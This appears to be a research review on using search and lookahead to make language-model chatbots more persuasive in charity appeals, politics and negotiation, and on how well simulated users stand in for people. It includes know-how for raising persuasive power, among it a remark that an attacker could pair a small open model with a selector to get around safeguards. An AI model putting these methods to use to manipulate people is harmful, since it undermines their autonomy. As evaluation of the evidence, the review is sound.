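Yu and colleagues' program, GDP-Zero, stores only the sequence of dialogue acts, or kinds of move. It chooses from seven: logical, emotional and credibility appeals, a question about the donor's views, a request for a donation, a greeting, and "other". Each time the search passes through a sequence, ChatGPT writes a new version of the exchange, until the program has a few versions (three in most tests) to sample from. The average for "question, then logical appeal" therefore reflects several possible conversations. Researchers call this open-loop search.

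ChatGPT does four jobs inside the program. To set the prior, it suggests the next dialogue act 15 times, and the program turns the counts into probabilities, adding one to each count so that no act starts with a probability of zero. ChatGPT also writes the persuader's lines and the donor's answers. Its fourth job is to estimate the donor's willingness to give. The program adds a request for a donation to the imagined conversation, samples the donor's reaction ten times, and averages the scores, which range from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation. Two donations, three positive reactions at 0.5 each, four neutral ones and one refusal would average 0.25.

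After the last simulation, GDP-Zero picks the most-visited act and sends the highest-scoring message it wrote for that act during the search. This final step is a small best-of-N selection in which the scores come from simulated conversations instead of a reward model. The printed rule for selecting acts during the search leaves out the prior P(s,a), although the algorithm stores it, so it isn't clear how strongly ChatGPT's initial probabilities for the acts influence the search.

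The prior and the willingness estimate together need 25 samples per simulation, or about 250 for ten simulations and 1,250 for fifty. These totals don't include the imagined dialogue, which ChatGPT also writes.

### Did GDP-Zero do better than plain ChatGPT?

The comparison was reasonably fair to ChatGPT because, in the human trial, plain ChatGPT also chose a dialogue act first and then wrote a message to match, using the same instructions as GDP-Zero. The main difference was that GDP-Zero searched before choosing the act.

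The automated comparison covered 154 turns from 20 recorded conversations. GDP-Zero's win rate reached 59% with fifty simulations, but a single setting mattered about as much as the amount of search. That setting was the starting score for untried acts, and a higher score encourages the program to explore. With ten simulations, raising the score from 0 to 0.25 lifted the win rate from 51% to 58%, but raising it to 0.5 lowered the win rate to 53%. A tester who tried only one setting could easily conclude that search does nothing.

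ChatGPT was also a biased judge. When Yu and colleagues showed it two identical replies, it chose the one listed first 95% of the time, so they randomised the order. It tended to prefer longer replies too. Plain ChatGPT beat the human replies from the original conversations in about 89% of comparisons and GDP-Zero beat them in 87% to 91%, so search made almost no difference on this measure.

In the trial with people, the planner ran ten simulations for each message, which took about 35 seconds. A third group talked to a chatbot that chose dialogue acts with rules based on expert knowledge and used ChatGPT only to write the messages. Participants rated the chatbots from 1 to 5.

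| Participants' rating | Expert rules (36 people) | Plain ChatGPT (35) | GDP-Zero (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased my intention to donate | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 |
| Made strong arguments | 3.89 | 3.91 | 4.28 |
| Was convincing | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| Used varied strategies | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.95 |
| Sounded natural | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.38 |

Yu and colleagues mark GDP-Zero's scores as significantly better in every row except variety. They don't mark its small lead in donation probability as significant, though that measure is closer to what a charity or a fraudster would care about. Of the 216 participants, 74 didn't finish, and Yu and colleagues removed another 31 for failing a check or writing too little. They don't report how many people dropped out with each chatbot. If people gave up on GDP-Zero because it was slow, the ones who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested. I think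 the trial is decent evidence that people liked the planned conversations more, but weak evidence that they gave more.

GDP-Zero's behaviour differed from ChatGPT's as one would expect from lookahead. It asked for a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often in the next five. Early on, ChatGPT relied heavily on logical appeals, while GDP-Zero used logic, emotion and the charity's credibility more evenly. When ChatGPT judged the replies, it chose the planned one 71% of the time after a donor had reacted negatively and 59% after a positive reaction, so planning may help most with reluctant people.

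Yu and colleagues also tested a version in which the tree stored fixed wording instead of dialogue acts. The win rate against human-written replies fell from 91% to 88%, close to the 87% that ChatGPT achieved without planning. Most of the gain from planning in that test therefore depended on allowing for different answers to the same move.

### Nested rollouts

*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, from November 2025, replaces the tree with a set of weights, one for each dialogue act. Its planner, NRPA-GD, simulates a conversation until it succeeds or reaches a turn limit. It picks acts at random, but acts with higher weights are more likely to be picked. A successful conversation scores 1, minus 0.001 for each turn. The planner simulates several conversations, stores the best sequence of acts so far and raises the weights of the acts in it.

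The update raises the winning act's weight by α(1 − P), where P is the act's current probability and α is the learning rate, so an act that is already likely gains little. It lowers the weight of every other act in proportion to that act's own probability. With three equally likely acts and α set to 1, one update raises the winning act's probability from 33% to about 58% and lowers the others to about 21% each.

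NRPA-GD differs from GDP-Zero in two main ways. It scores a move by how a complete simulated conversation ended, whereas GDP-Zero stops partway and estimates how willing the donor seems. NRPA-GD also gives each act one weight for the whole conversation, so the weights alone can't record that asking for money works at turn six but fails at turn one. Only the stored sequence holds that kind of information.

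Level 1 plays out a batch of imagined conversations and adjusts the weights after each one. Nesting adds a second loop, level 2, which runs all of level 1 several times and adjusts its own weights after each run. The listed settings allow ten rounds per level and ten turns per conversation, so a single decision can take up to 10 conversations at level 1 or 100 at level 2. With one call for each side of every turn, that is up to 200 or 2,000 calls, not counting the checks for success. (A passage in the appendix gives five rounds per level, which would mean 5 or 25 conversations.) The planner also stops early when it finds no improvement, which reduces the number of calls.

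| Planner | Time on charity messages | Win rate against ChatGPT, charity | Win rate against ChatGPT, emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero, 50 simulations | 636 seconds | 59% | 52% |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 239 seconds | 69% | 63% |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 1,039 seconds | 77% | 75% |

These win rates come from another language model judging single replies, as in the original GDP-Zero test. They suggest that NRPA-GD uses its calls better than tree search does, at least by that judge's standards.

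NRPA-GD achieved success rates of 100% in emotional support, Italian tutoring and bargaining, or slightly less with some underlying models, but all of these results came from conversations with simulated users. A small language model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, also reached 99% to 100% in tutoring and bargaining, probably more because the simulated students and sellers gave in easily than because of the planner. Human annotators generally preferred level 2 overall when they compared samples of the conversations, but they compared it only with level 1, so their preference is not direct evidence that NRPA-GD does better with people than a plain model.

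In bargaining, a planner can also do worse on an outcome that its score leaves out. With ChatGPT as the underlying model, moving from level 1 to level 2 shortened negotiations from 3.1 turns to 2.6, but the buyer got a worse price. The stated reward counts success and speed but not price, so it favored settling quickly even at a worse price. This doesn't always happen, since the price improved slightly with GPT-4o-mini. A persuasion test could have the same problem if it scored a planner on people's willingness to give and then measured the amount given.

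In *UP-NRPA*, largely the same team (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later gave their planner a description of the person's personality and decision-making style. They tested it on simulated people who resisted the appeal with tactics such as stalling or doubting the charity. With GPT-4o-mini, success on charity appeals rose from 75% with five rounds of search to 97% with twenty. In the same results table, GDP-Zero succeeds 33% of the time, below the 47% for a standard prompt. These results show how much a planner's reported ability can depend on the test, but they aren't good evidence that GDP-Zero makes a model worse, because Wang and colleagues don't list the underlying model for either the GDP-Zero or the standard prompt figure.

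### How an opponent model differs

Someone has to supply the portrait that UP-NRPA uses, whereas an opponent model estimates this kind of information from the conversation. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the other person, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every reply using Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the chance of that reply if the hypothesis were true.

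Suppose the program assigns a 50% probability to a donor distrusting the charity and 50% to her being short of money. It asks what is holding her back. A distrustful donor would mention overheads 80% of the time, and a donor short of money would do so 10% of the time. If she mentions overheads, the probability of distrust rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If she doesn't, it falls to 18%.

The question is useful because the best next message depends on the answer. Suppose spending figures would persuade 60% of distrustful donors and 10% of those short of money, while suggesting a very small gift would persuade 20% of the first group and 50% of the second. Either message works 35% of the time if the program sends it without asking, but asking first and then picking the better message raises the success rate to 49%.

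Some systems choose questions by how much information they expect to gain, without predicting how they will use the answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is highest when all the hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The question about what is holding the donor back would yield about 0.40 bits out of a possible 1. A question that both kinds of donor would answer identically, such as whether children deserve help, would yield nothing.

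A question with an unpredictable answer can also provide very little information. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of guessing a famous person. In their example, asking whether the person is European yields 0.80 bits of information, while asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal yields 0.01, because the model couldn't predict that answer even if given the person's name.

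Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often did badly when it had to keep track of the game by rereading the transcript. It proposed people who didn't fit earlier answers and became too confident too soon, and both problems grew as the game went on. Their program instead checks each hypothesis against every previous answer and discards those that don't fit. Across their tests of 20 Questions, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simply asking the model to play.

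*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with lookahead. Its program considers three questions at each step and looks two questions ahead. It averages over the possible answers, because the other party chooses them, and takes the best of its own possible follow-ups. Success rose from 28% to 46% in murder-mystery games and from 58% to 83% in 20 Questions, with the same language model asking and answering. The number of branches grows as (M·K)^D, where M is the number of questions, K the number of possible answers and D the depth, so the program stores and reuses the model's estimates to reduce computation.

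Modeling an opponent is easier in a guessing game than in persuasion, because the hidden object stays the same throughout the game, while a donor's beliefs may change in response to the chatbot. The program also needs a usable list of hypotheses, and a donor's real reason for hesitating may not be on it.

Negotiation is a closer test, because each party has private priorities. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses a language model to interpret what the opponent says and keeps an explicit probability for each of six possible priority orderings. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated six-party talks about building a sports facility. The program combined evidence from the parties' proposed deals and the preferences they expressed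 in words.

With prompting alone, all six parties reached agreement in 37% of runs. This rose to 46% when only the leading party used an opponent model, and to 62% when every party did. When the language model instead estimated the others' preferences directly, without Bayes' rule, the rates were 40% with only the leader doing so and 32% with every party doing so, so explicit probabilities seem to have mattered. Evidence from the parties' words added less, since a leader whose opponent model used only the proposed deals reached agreement in 45% of runs, compared with 46% for the full method.

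The 46% figure is more relevant for a lone persuader, since a target won't usually run a matching model to help the two sides agree. Konishi and colleagues also assume that the parties are broadly truthful about what they want, but donors often aren't. Someone who says "money is tight this month" may be refusing politely, and a program that treated this as true would suggest a smaller donation when her real objection was to the charity.

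## Does searching before speaking persuade real people more?

Choosing among several drafts makes a language model more persuasive to real people. The gain is substantial for models with little conversational training but well under one percentage point for polished commercial models. The evidence on lookahead is much weaker, because the closest trials with people were small or old, or gave the planner other advantages. No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a trial in which people talked to the same model with and without multi-step search, although a company or government could have run one without publishing it.

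### Picking the best of twelve replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest relevant test. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for an assigned side, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

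For best-of-N selection, a GPT-4o reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations selected from 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment).

This is one-step selection without rollouts, so the trial doesn't measure what lookahead would add. The selection may still have provided some of the same benefit. Participants rated the statement only before and after the whole conversation, so the reward model presumably learned to favour some replies that helped persuade people later.

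Selection worked best on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, two open models that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation themselves, where it added an average of 2.32 percentage points (pp). Llama-3.1-8B's effect rose from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards on a company's best model could therefore make up some of the difference in persuasiveness by using a small open model with a good selector.

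The researchers also tried further training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, so that the model would imitate what had worked. This added only 0.26 pp, which could be due to chance. At least in this trial, comparing drafts during the conversation beat imitating past successes, which is mild evidence against the idea that training can easily replace search. (Training on simulated conversations that branch several turns ahead is a different method, and the trial didn't include it.)

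The results were much less impressive for models that companies had already trained extensively:

| Experiment | Models | Replies per turn | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 12 | −0.08 pp |
| Third | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | 20 | +0.80 pp |
| Weighted average | | | +0.63 pp |

The average gain is statistically significant but small. If a plain model moved participants by 10 points, the same model with a selector would move them by about 10.6. The two experiments don't clearly conflict. The p-value for the first result implies a margin of error of nearly one point each way, so that result is barely compatible with a true gain of 0.80 pp. The third experiment used more drafts and mostly newer models, and either change could have increased the gain.

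Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models may write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from. If twelve drafts make the same three points in slightly different words, even a perfect reward model can't pick one that is much more persuasive than the rest.

They also call their estimate a likely lower bound, because all the drafts at a given turn came from the same prompt. A model instructed to tell stories wrote twelve stories, so the selector could not choose between a story and a set of figures. The trial therefore held constant the kind of move, which is the main thing a dialogue planner like GDP-Zero varies in its search. I wouldn't read +0.63 pp as a ceiling on what search can do with a polished model.

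### How selection compares with other changes

The experiments also put a size on several simpler ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 pp |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 pp |
| Selection by a reward model, open models | 2.32 pp |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 pp |
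| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 pp |
| Selection by a reward model, companies' models | 0.63 pp |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 pp |

With a company's model, choosing the right prompt increased persuasion more than three times as much as choosing among drafts did. Prompts that told the model to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did significantly worse than one that told it to be as persuasive as it could. So a team that used one mediocre prompt and then chose among drafts would probably still underestimate the model's ability to persuade.

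These changes can also add up. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personal information looked most promising. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 pp, and 26.5 pp among participants who had started out disagreeing, compared with 9.4 pp across all conditions. The gap between an average set-up and a strong one is large, but selection accounts for only part of it.

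Information about the participant is the closest thing in this trial to an opponent model. Depending on the experiment, the persuading model or the reward model received the participant's initial rating and their explanation for it. Later experiments also included age, education, politics and other details. This information increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method of using it added more than 1 percentage point.

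This result suggests that a detailed profile doesn't make a chatbot much more persuasive. But an opponent model also updates its estimate of the person during the conversation, which the trial didn't test. The models without a profile could still read everything the participant wrote, so the comparison only measures the value of knowing more at the start.

In the open models, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, whereas imitation training raised it by 4.89. The false claims probably don't explain why selection made the models more persuasive, though. Telling Llama-3.1-405B to make up information made its claims less accurate but did not make it more persuasive.

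### Tree search with a model of the listener

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, tested a chatbot that looked ahead. It argued with British participants about whether to abolish the £9,000 fee for university students, always taking the side they opposed. The chatbot contained no language model. It chose from a fixed set of written arguments, and participants picked their objections from a menu.

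Before each move, the chatbot ran 1,000 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. It scored each imagined dialogue on how much the person would end up believing the chatbot's conclusion and on how well its arguments matched the person's concerns, such as fairness or the economy. It based its estimates on other people's answers, and predicted which concerns mattered most to each participant from their personality test and background. Participants waited half a second to five seconds for a reply.

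The baseline chatbot chose at random from the arguments that answered at least one of the participant's latest objections. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average change in belief was 0.162 among the 126 people who talked to the planner and 0.139 among the 119 who talked to the baseline. The difference is about 0.4% of the scale's length.

Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the planner did better because beliefs changed significantly in its group (p = 0.018) but not in the baseline group (p = 0.84). But a change can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two groups barely differ, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference. They acknowledge that the gains were modest. About 52% of the planner's participants moved in the intended direction, compared with 49% for the baseline, but 41% moved the wrong way, compared with 37% for the baseline.

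The breakdown by type of conversation also complicates the case for the planner. When the chatbot answered all of a participant's objections, the random baseline produced a larger average change than the planner, 0.203 against 0.165. The planner's advantage came from the remaining conversations, and it had fewer of those because it answered every objection in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for the baseline. The planner may have helped mainly by leaving fewer objections open, which a simple checklist could also do. This explanation is tentative because the subgroups are small and the researchers couldn't assign people to them at random.

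Even if the chatbot with search had been clearly more persuasive in the 2021 trial, the result would not have isolated the effect of search, because the baseline lacked both the search and the model of the listener. In an earlier experiment with 100 participants, two of the same researchers tested a chatbot that picked the counterargument that best matched the person's concerns, without searching ahead. It persuaded people better than a chatbot that picked arguments at random. A third group in the 2021 trial, with the listener model but no tree search, would have shown whether searching ahead added anything.

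### One negotiator, with and without rollouts

An older experiment does make the right comparison, although in bargaining. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,808 negotiations between people who had to divide some books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items and could score up to 10 points, or zero if they failed to agree.

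In the planning version, the same network wrote ten possible messages and ran five rollouts for each to choose among them. The researchers also trained a second version of the network by having it practise against a copy of the original. They tested both networks, with and without rollouts, against the original network and against people who thought they were negotiating with another person.

| Negotiator and opponent | Score without rollouts | Score with rollouts | Deals without rollouts | Deals with rollouts |
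|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, against the network | 5.4 | 7.3 | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Original, against people | 4.7 | 5.2 | 76.5% | 72.1% |
| Practised, against the network | 7.1 | 8.3 | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| Practised, against people | 4.3 | 4.6 | 67.3% | 57.2% |

Rollouts raised the score in every row, but only about a quarter as much with people as with the simulated opponent. They made the simulated opponent more likely to agree to a deal, but people less likely. When people accepted a deal, rollouts raised the original network's share from 6.2 to 7.1 points, so the negotiator seems to have demanded more when it used them, which led more people to refuse.

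In the first row, the planner ran its simulations with the same network it was playing against, so its forecasts of that opponent were about as good as forecasts can be. No planner has this advantage with a person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gives a more recent reason for caution. It finds that plainly prompted language models don't reproduce how people's beliefs change over a conversation.

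The 2017 network is far weaker than any current model, and the messages in its training data averaged fewer than eight words. The half-point gain with people is therefore weak evidence of how much rollouts would help a modern chatbot. I still take the gap between the two kinds of opponent seriously because it appears in both versions of the network.

### The nearest recent test

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built a system called TreeDebater that rehearses before a formal debate. It proposes claims, imagines the counterarguments to each one and the answers to those, and lowers a claim's score according to its strongest counterargument. The rule is roughly

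strength of a claim = its own score − γ × strength of the best counterargument

where γ sets how much the counterargument matters. Suppose γ is 0.5. A claim that scores 0.9 but faces a counterargument of strength 0.8 ends up at 0.5, while a claim that scores 0.7 and faces a counterargument of strength 0.3 ends up at 0.55. The less impressive claim wins because it holds up better under attack.

Human judges compared TreeDebater with an earlier system, Agent4Debate, when both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They preferred TreeDebater 1.5 times as often as Agent4Debate in comparisons of single speeches and 3.5 times as often in comparisons of whole debates. Because both systems used the same model, this is some evidence that planning helps persuade people.

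However, Agent4Debate already adds to a plain model by dividing the work among agents that search, analyse, write and review. TreeDebater also has several features besides the rehearsal: a simulated audience that criticises drafts, examples from human debates and a controller that adjusts the length of each speech. The controller could have affected the results, because Wang and colleagues cut off any speech that ran over time, and only TreeDebater could check and correct its speaking time beforehand. If Agent4Debate often lost its closing sentences, judges might have preferred TreeDebater even without any planning.

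GDP-Zero is therefore the closest test of a planner attached to a modern chatbot, but its trial with people was too small to show whether planning affects donations.

### How much comes from sheer volume?

A prompted model can already persuade people better than experts can, without any added search procedure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, the models were prompted to provide information, the strategy that had done best in the 2025 trial.

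Their opponents had strong incentives. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

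| Persuader | Shift compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp |
| AI | about 14 pp |

The coaching let debaters practise with the AI that had beaten them, review their own conversations and look up what the AI would have said at any point. It raised their persuasive effect by 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

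The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With them, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

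The number of claims also predicted persuasion across the other conditions. In 13 conditions with human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect when measured on a logarithmic scale. It was a better predictor than the number of words. In the 2025 trial, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions.

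I think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage over human experts on political attitudes. It doesn't explain most of the AI's total effect, because the restricted AI lost two-thirds of its claims but only about 4 of its 14 points, and it still moved people as much as coached debaters did. I don't think this evidence supports the broader conclusion that planning hardly matters in short chats and that models win by presenting large numbers of facts, though *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a related claim in its title.

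These experiments also can't show that a planner would be useless. None of the 13 conditions included one, so the strong link between claims and persuasion doesn't show what a planner would have added at the same number of claims. The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so it doesn't isolate claims as the cause.

The 2025 selection results suggest that the gains didn't come only from the number of claims. In the open models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, this would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. For the companies' models in the third experiment, an extra 0.32 claims would account for about 0.10 pp of the 0.80 pp gain. These figures could be too low, because the first few claims may persuade more than later ones. But unless they are far too low, the reward model was mostly choosing better replies, not just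 replies with more facts.

Making more claims could also substitute for planning. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it may increase the chance that a person comes across the argument they're most receptive to. In a 300-word reply, a model can give a hesitant donor the spending figures, the story about one child and an answer to three common worries, without working out which of them she wants to hear. In a 50-word reply it has to choose, so a good forecast of her reaction becomes more useful.

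Donations may work differently from opinions. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the same firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI's prompt told it to explain concretely what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in an earlier study of political action. That study also found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act, so the amount of information may not explain the donations. The prompt came from trials with people, a slow kind of search that the researchers did before the first conversation.

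Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. They suggest testing whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Repeated conversations would give a planner more options than a single ten-minute chat, since it could learn what matters to someone in one conversation and use that in the next.

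The slowed-down AI would be a good starting point for the missing trial. Researchers could give two versions of the same model the same limit of about 50 words and the same 92-second wait, and let only one use the wait to search. The ten simulations that GDP-Zero ran for each message would fit comfortably within that time. Longer messages or faster replies then couldn't explain any difference between the two groups, and counting the claims made to each group would show whether the planner had included more facts.

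## How far can a simulated target stand in for a person?

Rehearsing for 90 seconds helps a planner only if its simulated donor reacts to the drafts roughly as the real donor would. Test teams face the same problem when they replace volunteers with simulations, which are cheap and can't be harmed by a persuader. *It's the Thought that Counts* criticizes fully simulated persuasion tests for assuming that language models represent human thinking well enough, which many researchers dispute. Partly for that reason, its test counts only attempts at persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues, who used real participants, also warn that tests with simulated users are limited by how realistic those users are.

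Planners and test teams need different kinds of accuracy. A planner only has to rank its drafts correctly. If a simulated donor overstates the effect of every draft by 10 points, the planner still sends the best one, but a test team that reported the donor's answers would overstate the effect by 10 points. Conversely, a simulator might get people's average response right but fail to predict which draft works better, which would make it useful for some tests but not for planning.

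### What the best of N drafts is worth

A calculation shows how much a planner can gain from an imperfect forecast. Suppose a simulator or reward model scores a model's drafts, and the scores and the drafts' true effects on the listener are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If the true effects have standard deviation σ, a draft that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected true effect ρσz above average. The factor ρ appears because part of any high score reflects chance rather than a larger true effect.

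The program sends the draft with the highest score. With N independent drafts, that score is on average m_N standard deviations above the mean, where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. So, compared with sending a draft at random,

gain = ρ · σ · m_N

The value of m_N is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 2.51 for 100. With σ = 1.5 pp and ρ = 0.3, chosen for illustration, picking the best of 12 adds 0.3 × 1.5 × 1.63 = 0.73 pp, and picking the best of 100 adds 1.13 pp.

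| Drafts | m_N | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.38 pp | 0.76 pp |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.73 pp | 1.47 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.13 pp | 2.26 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.46 pp | 2.92 pp |

Doubling either the accuracy of the forecast or the variety of the drafts doubles the gain. Writing more drafts helps much less, since someone who already compares 12 would need about a thousand to double the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their selector added little to companies' models because the drafts were so alike. That would mean a small σ, which fits the formula.

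The simulator's scores exaggerate the gain. If they are spread as widely as the true effects, the highest-scoring of 12 drafts appears to be about 2.4 percentage points better than average, when the true difference is 0.73. A test team that graded a planner with the planner's own simulator would report the 2.4-point gain.

The formula applies to a single choice among independent drafts. A real planner chooses again at every turn, and drafts from one prompt resemble one another, so the formula is better for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a result.

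### Do models know what changes a mind?

The best evidence on ρ for messages written by people comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to argue against and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They showed the replies one at a time to eight language models, each playing the original poster, and asked each model whether the reply had changed its view.

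The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. If the models' and people's yes-or-no verdicts come from splitting jointly normal scales near the middle, these kappas correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.12 to 0.28. The example's ρ of 0.3 would therefore be slightly optimistic for a language model that hasn't been trained for the task.

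That conversion may be too pessimistic for two reasons. Some unmarked replies may have failed only because the poster never read them, which no model could predict. Some models were also too easy or too hard to convince. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many replies that had failed with people, and GLM-4.7 rejected many that had succeeded. That kind of error would have less effect on a planner that ranked drafts for one person.

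People and models agreed on the obvious signs of a good argument, favouring longer replies and replies with links to sources. On subtler features, people responded better to replies that brought in new material and used confident language, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A charity planner that relied on these models might send too many credentials and too few stories about one child.

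This pattern suggests that a simulator is better at rejecting poor drafts than at choosing among good ones. When a weak model writes some very short, unsupported replies, the simulator can easily reject them. But a polished model's drafts differ mainly in the subtler features, which the simulator judges differently than people do.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found that language models were even less able to rank messages. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic and asked again. Six language models then each simulated every participant, given that person's initial opinion, demographic details and personality scores.

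Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in predicting people's final positions, which might be enough for a test team interested only in the average. But when the models ranked the three comments by how convincing the participant would find them, the rank correlation with the participant's own ranking was between −0.04 and 0.02. If ρ were that low, choosing among drafts would not make the message more persuasive, however many drafts there were.

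The two studies differ partly because they tested different things. Pohl and colleagues compared each participant's stated opinion of a comment with a prediction for that person, and participants disagreed widely about which comments were convincing. When people disagree that much, a planner needs to know the individual. The personas didn't provide this knowledge. Each model tended to favour the same comments whichever participant it was playing, and removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. Giving the models the participant's real starting opinion did help. When they had to guess that too, all six got the final opinions significantly wrong.

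Much richer profiles don't seem to solve the problem. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies of "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers to new questions correlated with the real people's answers at only 0.20 on average. The effect of a message on someone could be easier or harder to predict than their answers.

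### Simulated customers who don't leave

Simulated sales customers differ from real ones in a clear direction. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between a sales chatbot and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. A language model was given each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

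| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual non-buyers who resisted | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Eventual non-buyers who weighed up the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| All customers who weighed it up after a sales pitch | 45% | 75% |

The simulated buyers were on average within a tenth of a step of the real ones, but the simulated non-buyers were 0.40 steps too close to buying. Where a real customer wrote "not now" and went quiet, the simulated one asked about the price. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error to about a fifth. But the gap in error between the two groups hardly shrank, because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant.

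This is a single-author preprint about one company, and a language model did the classifying, although the result held up when Chen changed either model. The result is a serious problem for a planner, because a hard sell looks safer in simulation than it is. The negotiator that Lewis and colleagues built in 2017 had the same problem. Its rollouts won more deals from a simulated opponent and fewer from people. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report comparable agreement figures for negotiation.

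The largest comparison comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Similarity to people was scored out of 100, using six measures of behaviour, outcomes and feedback. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely complained when the chatbot made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates success rates.

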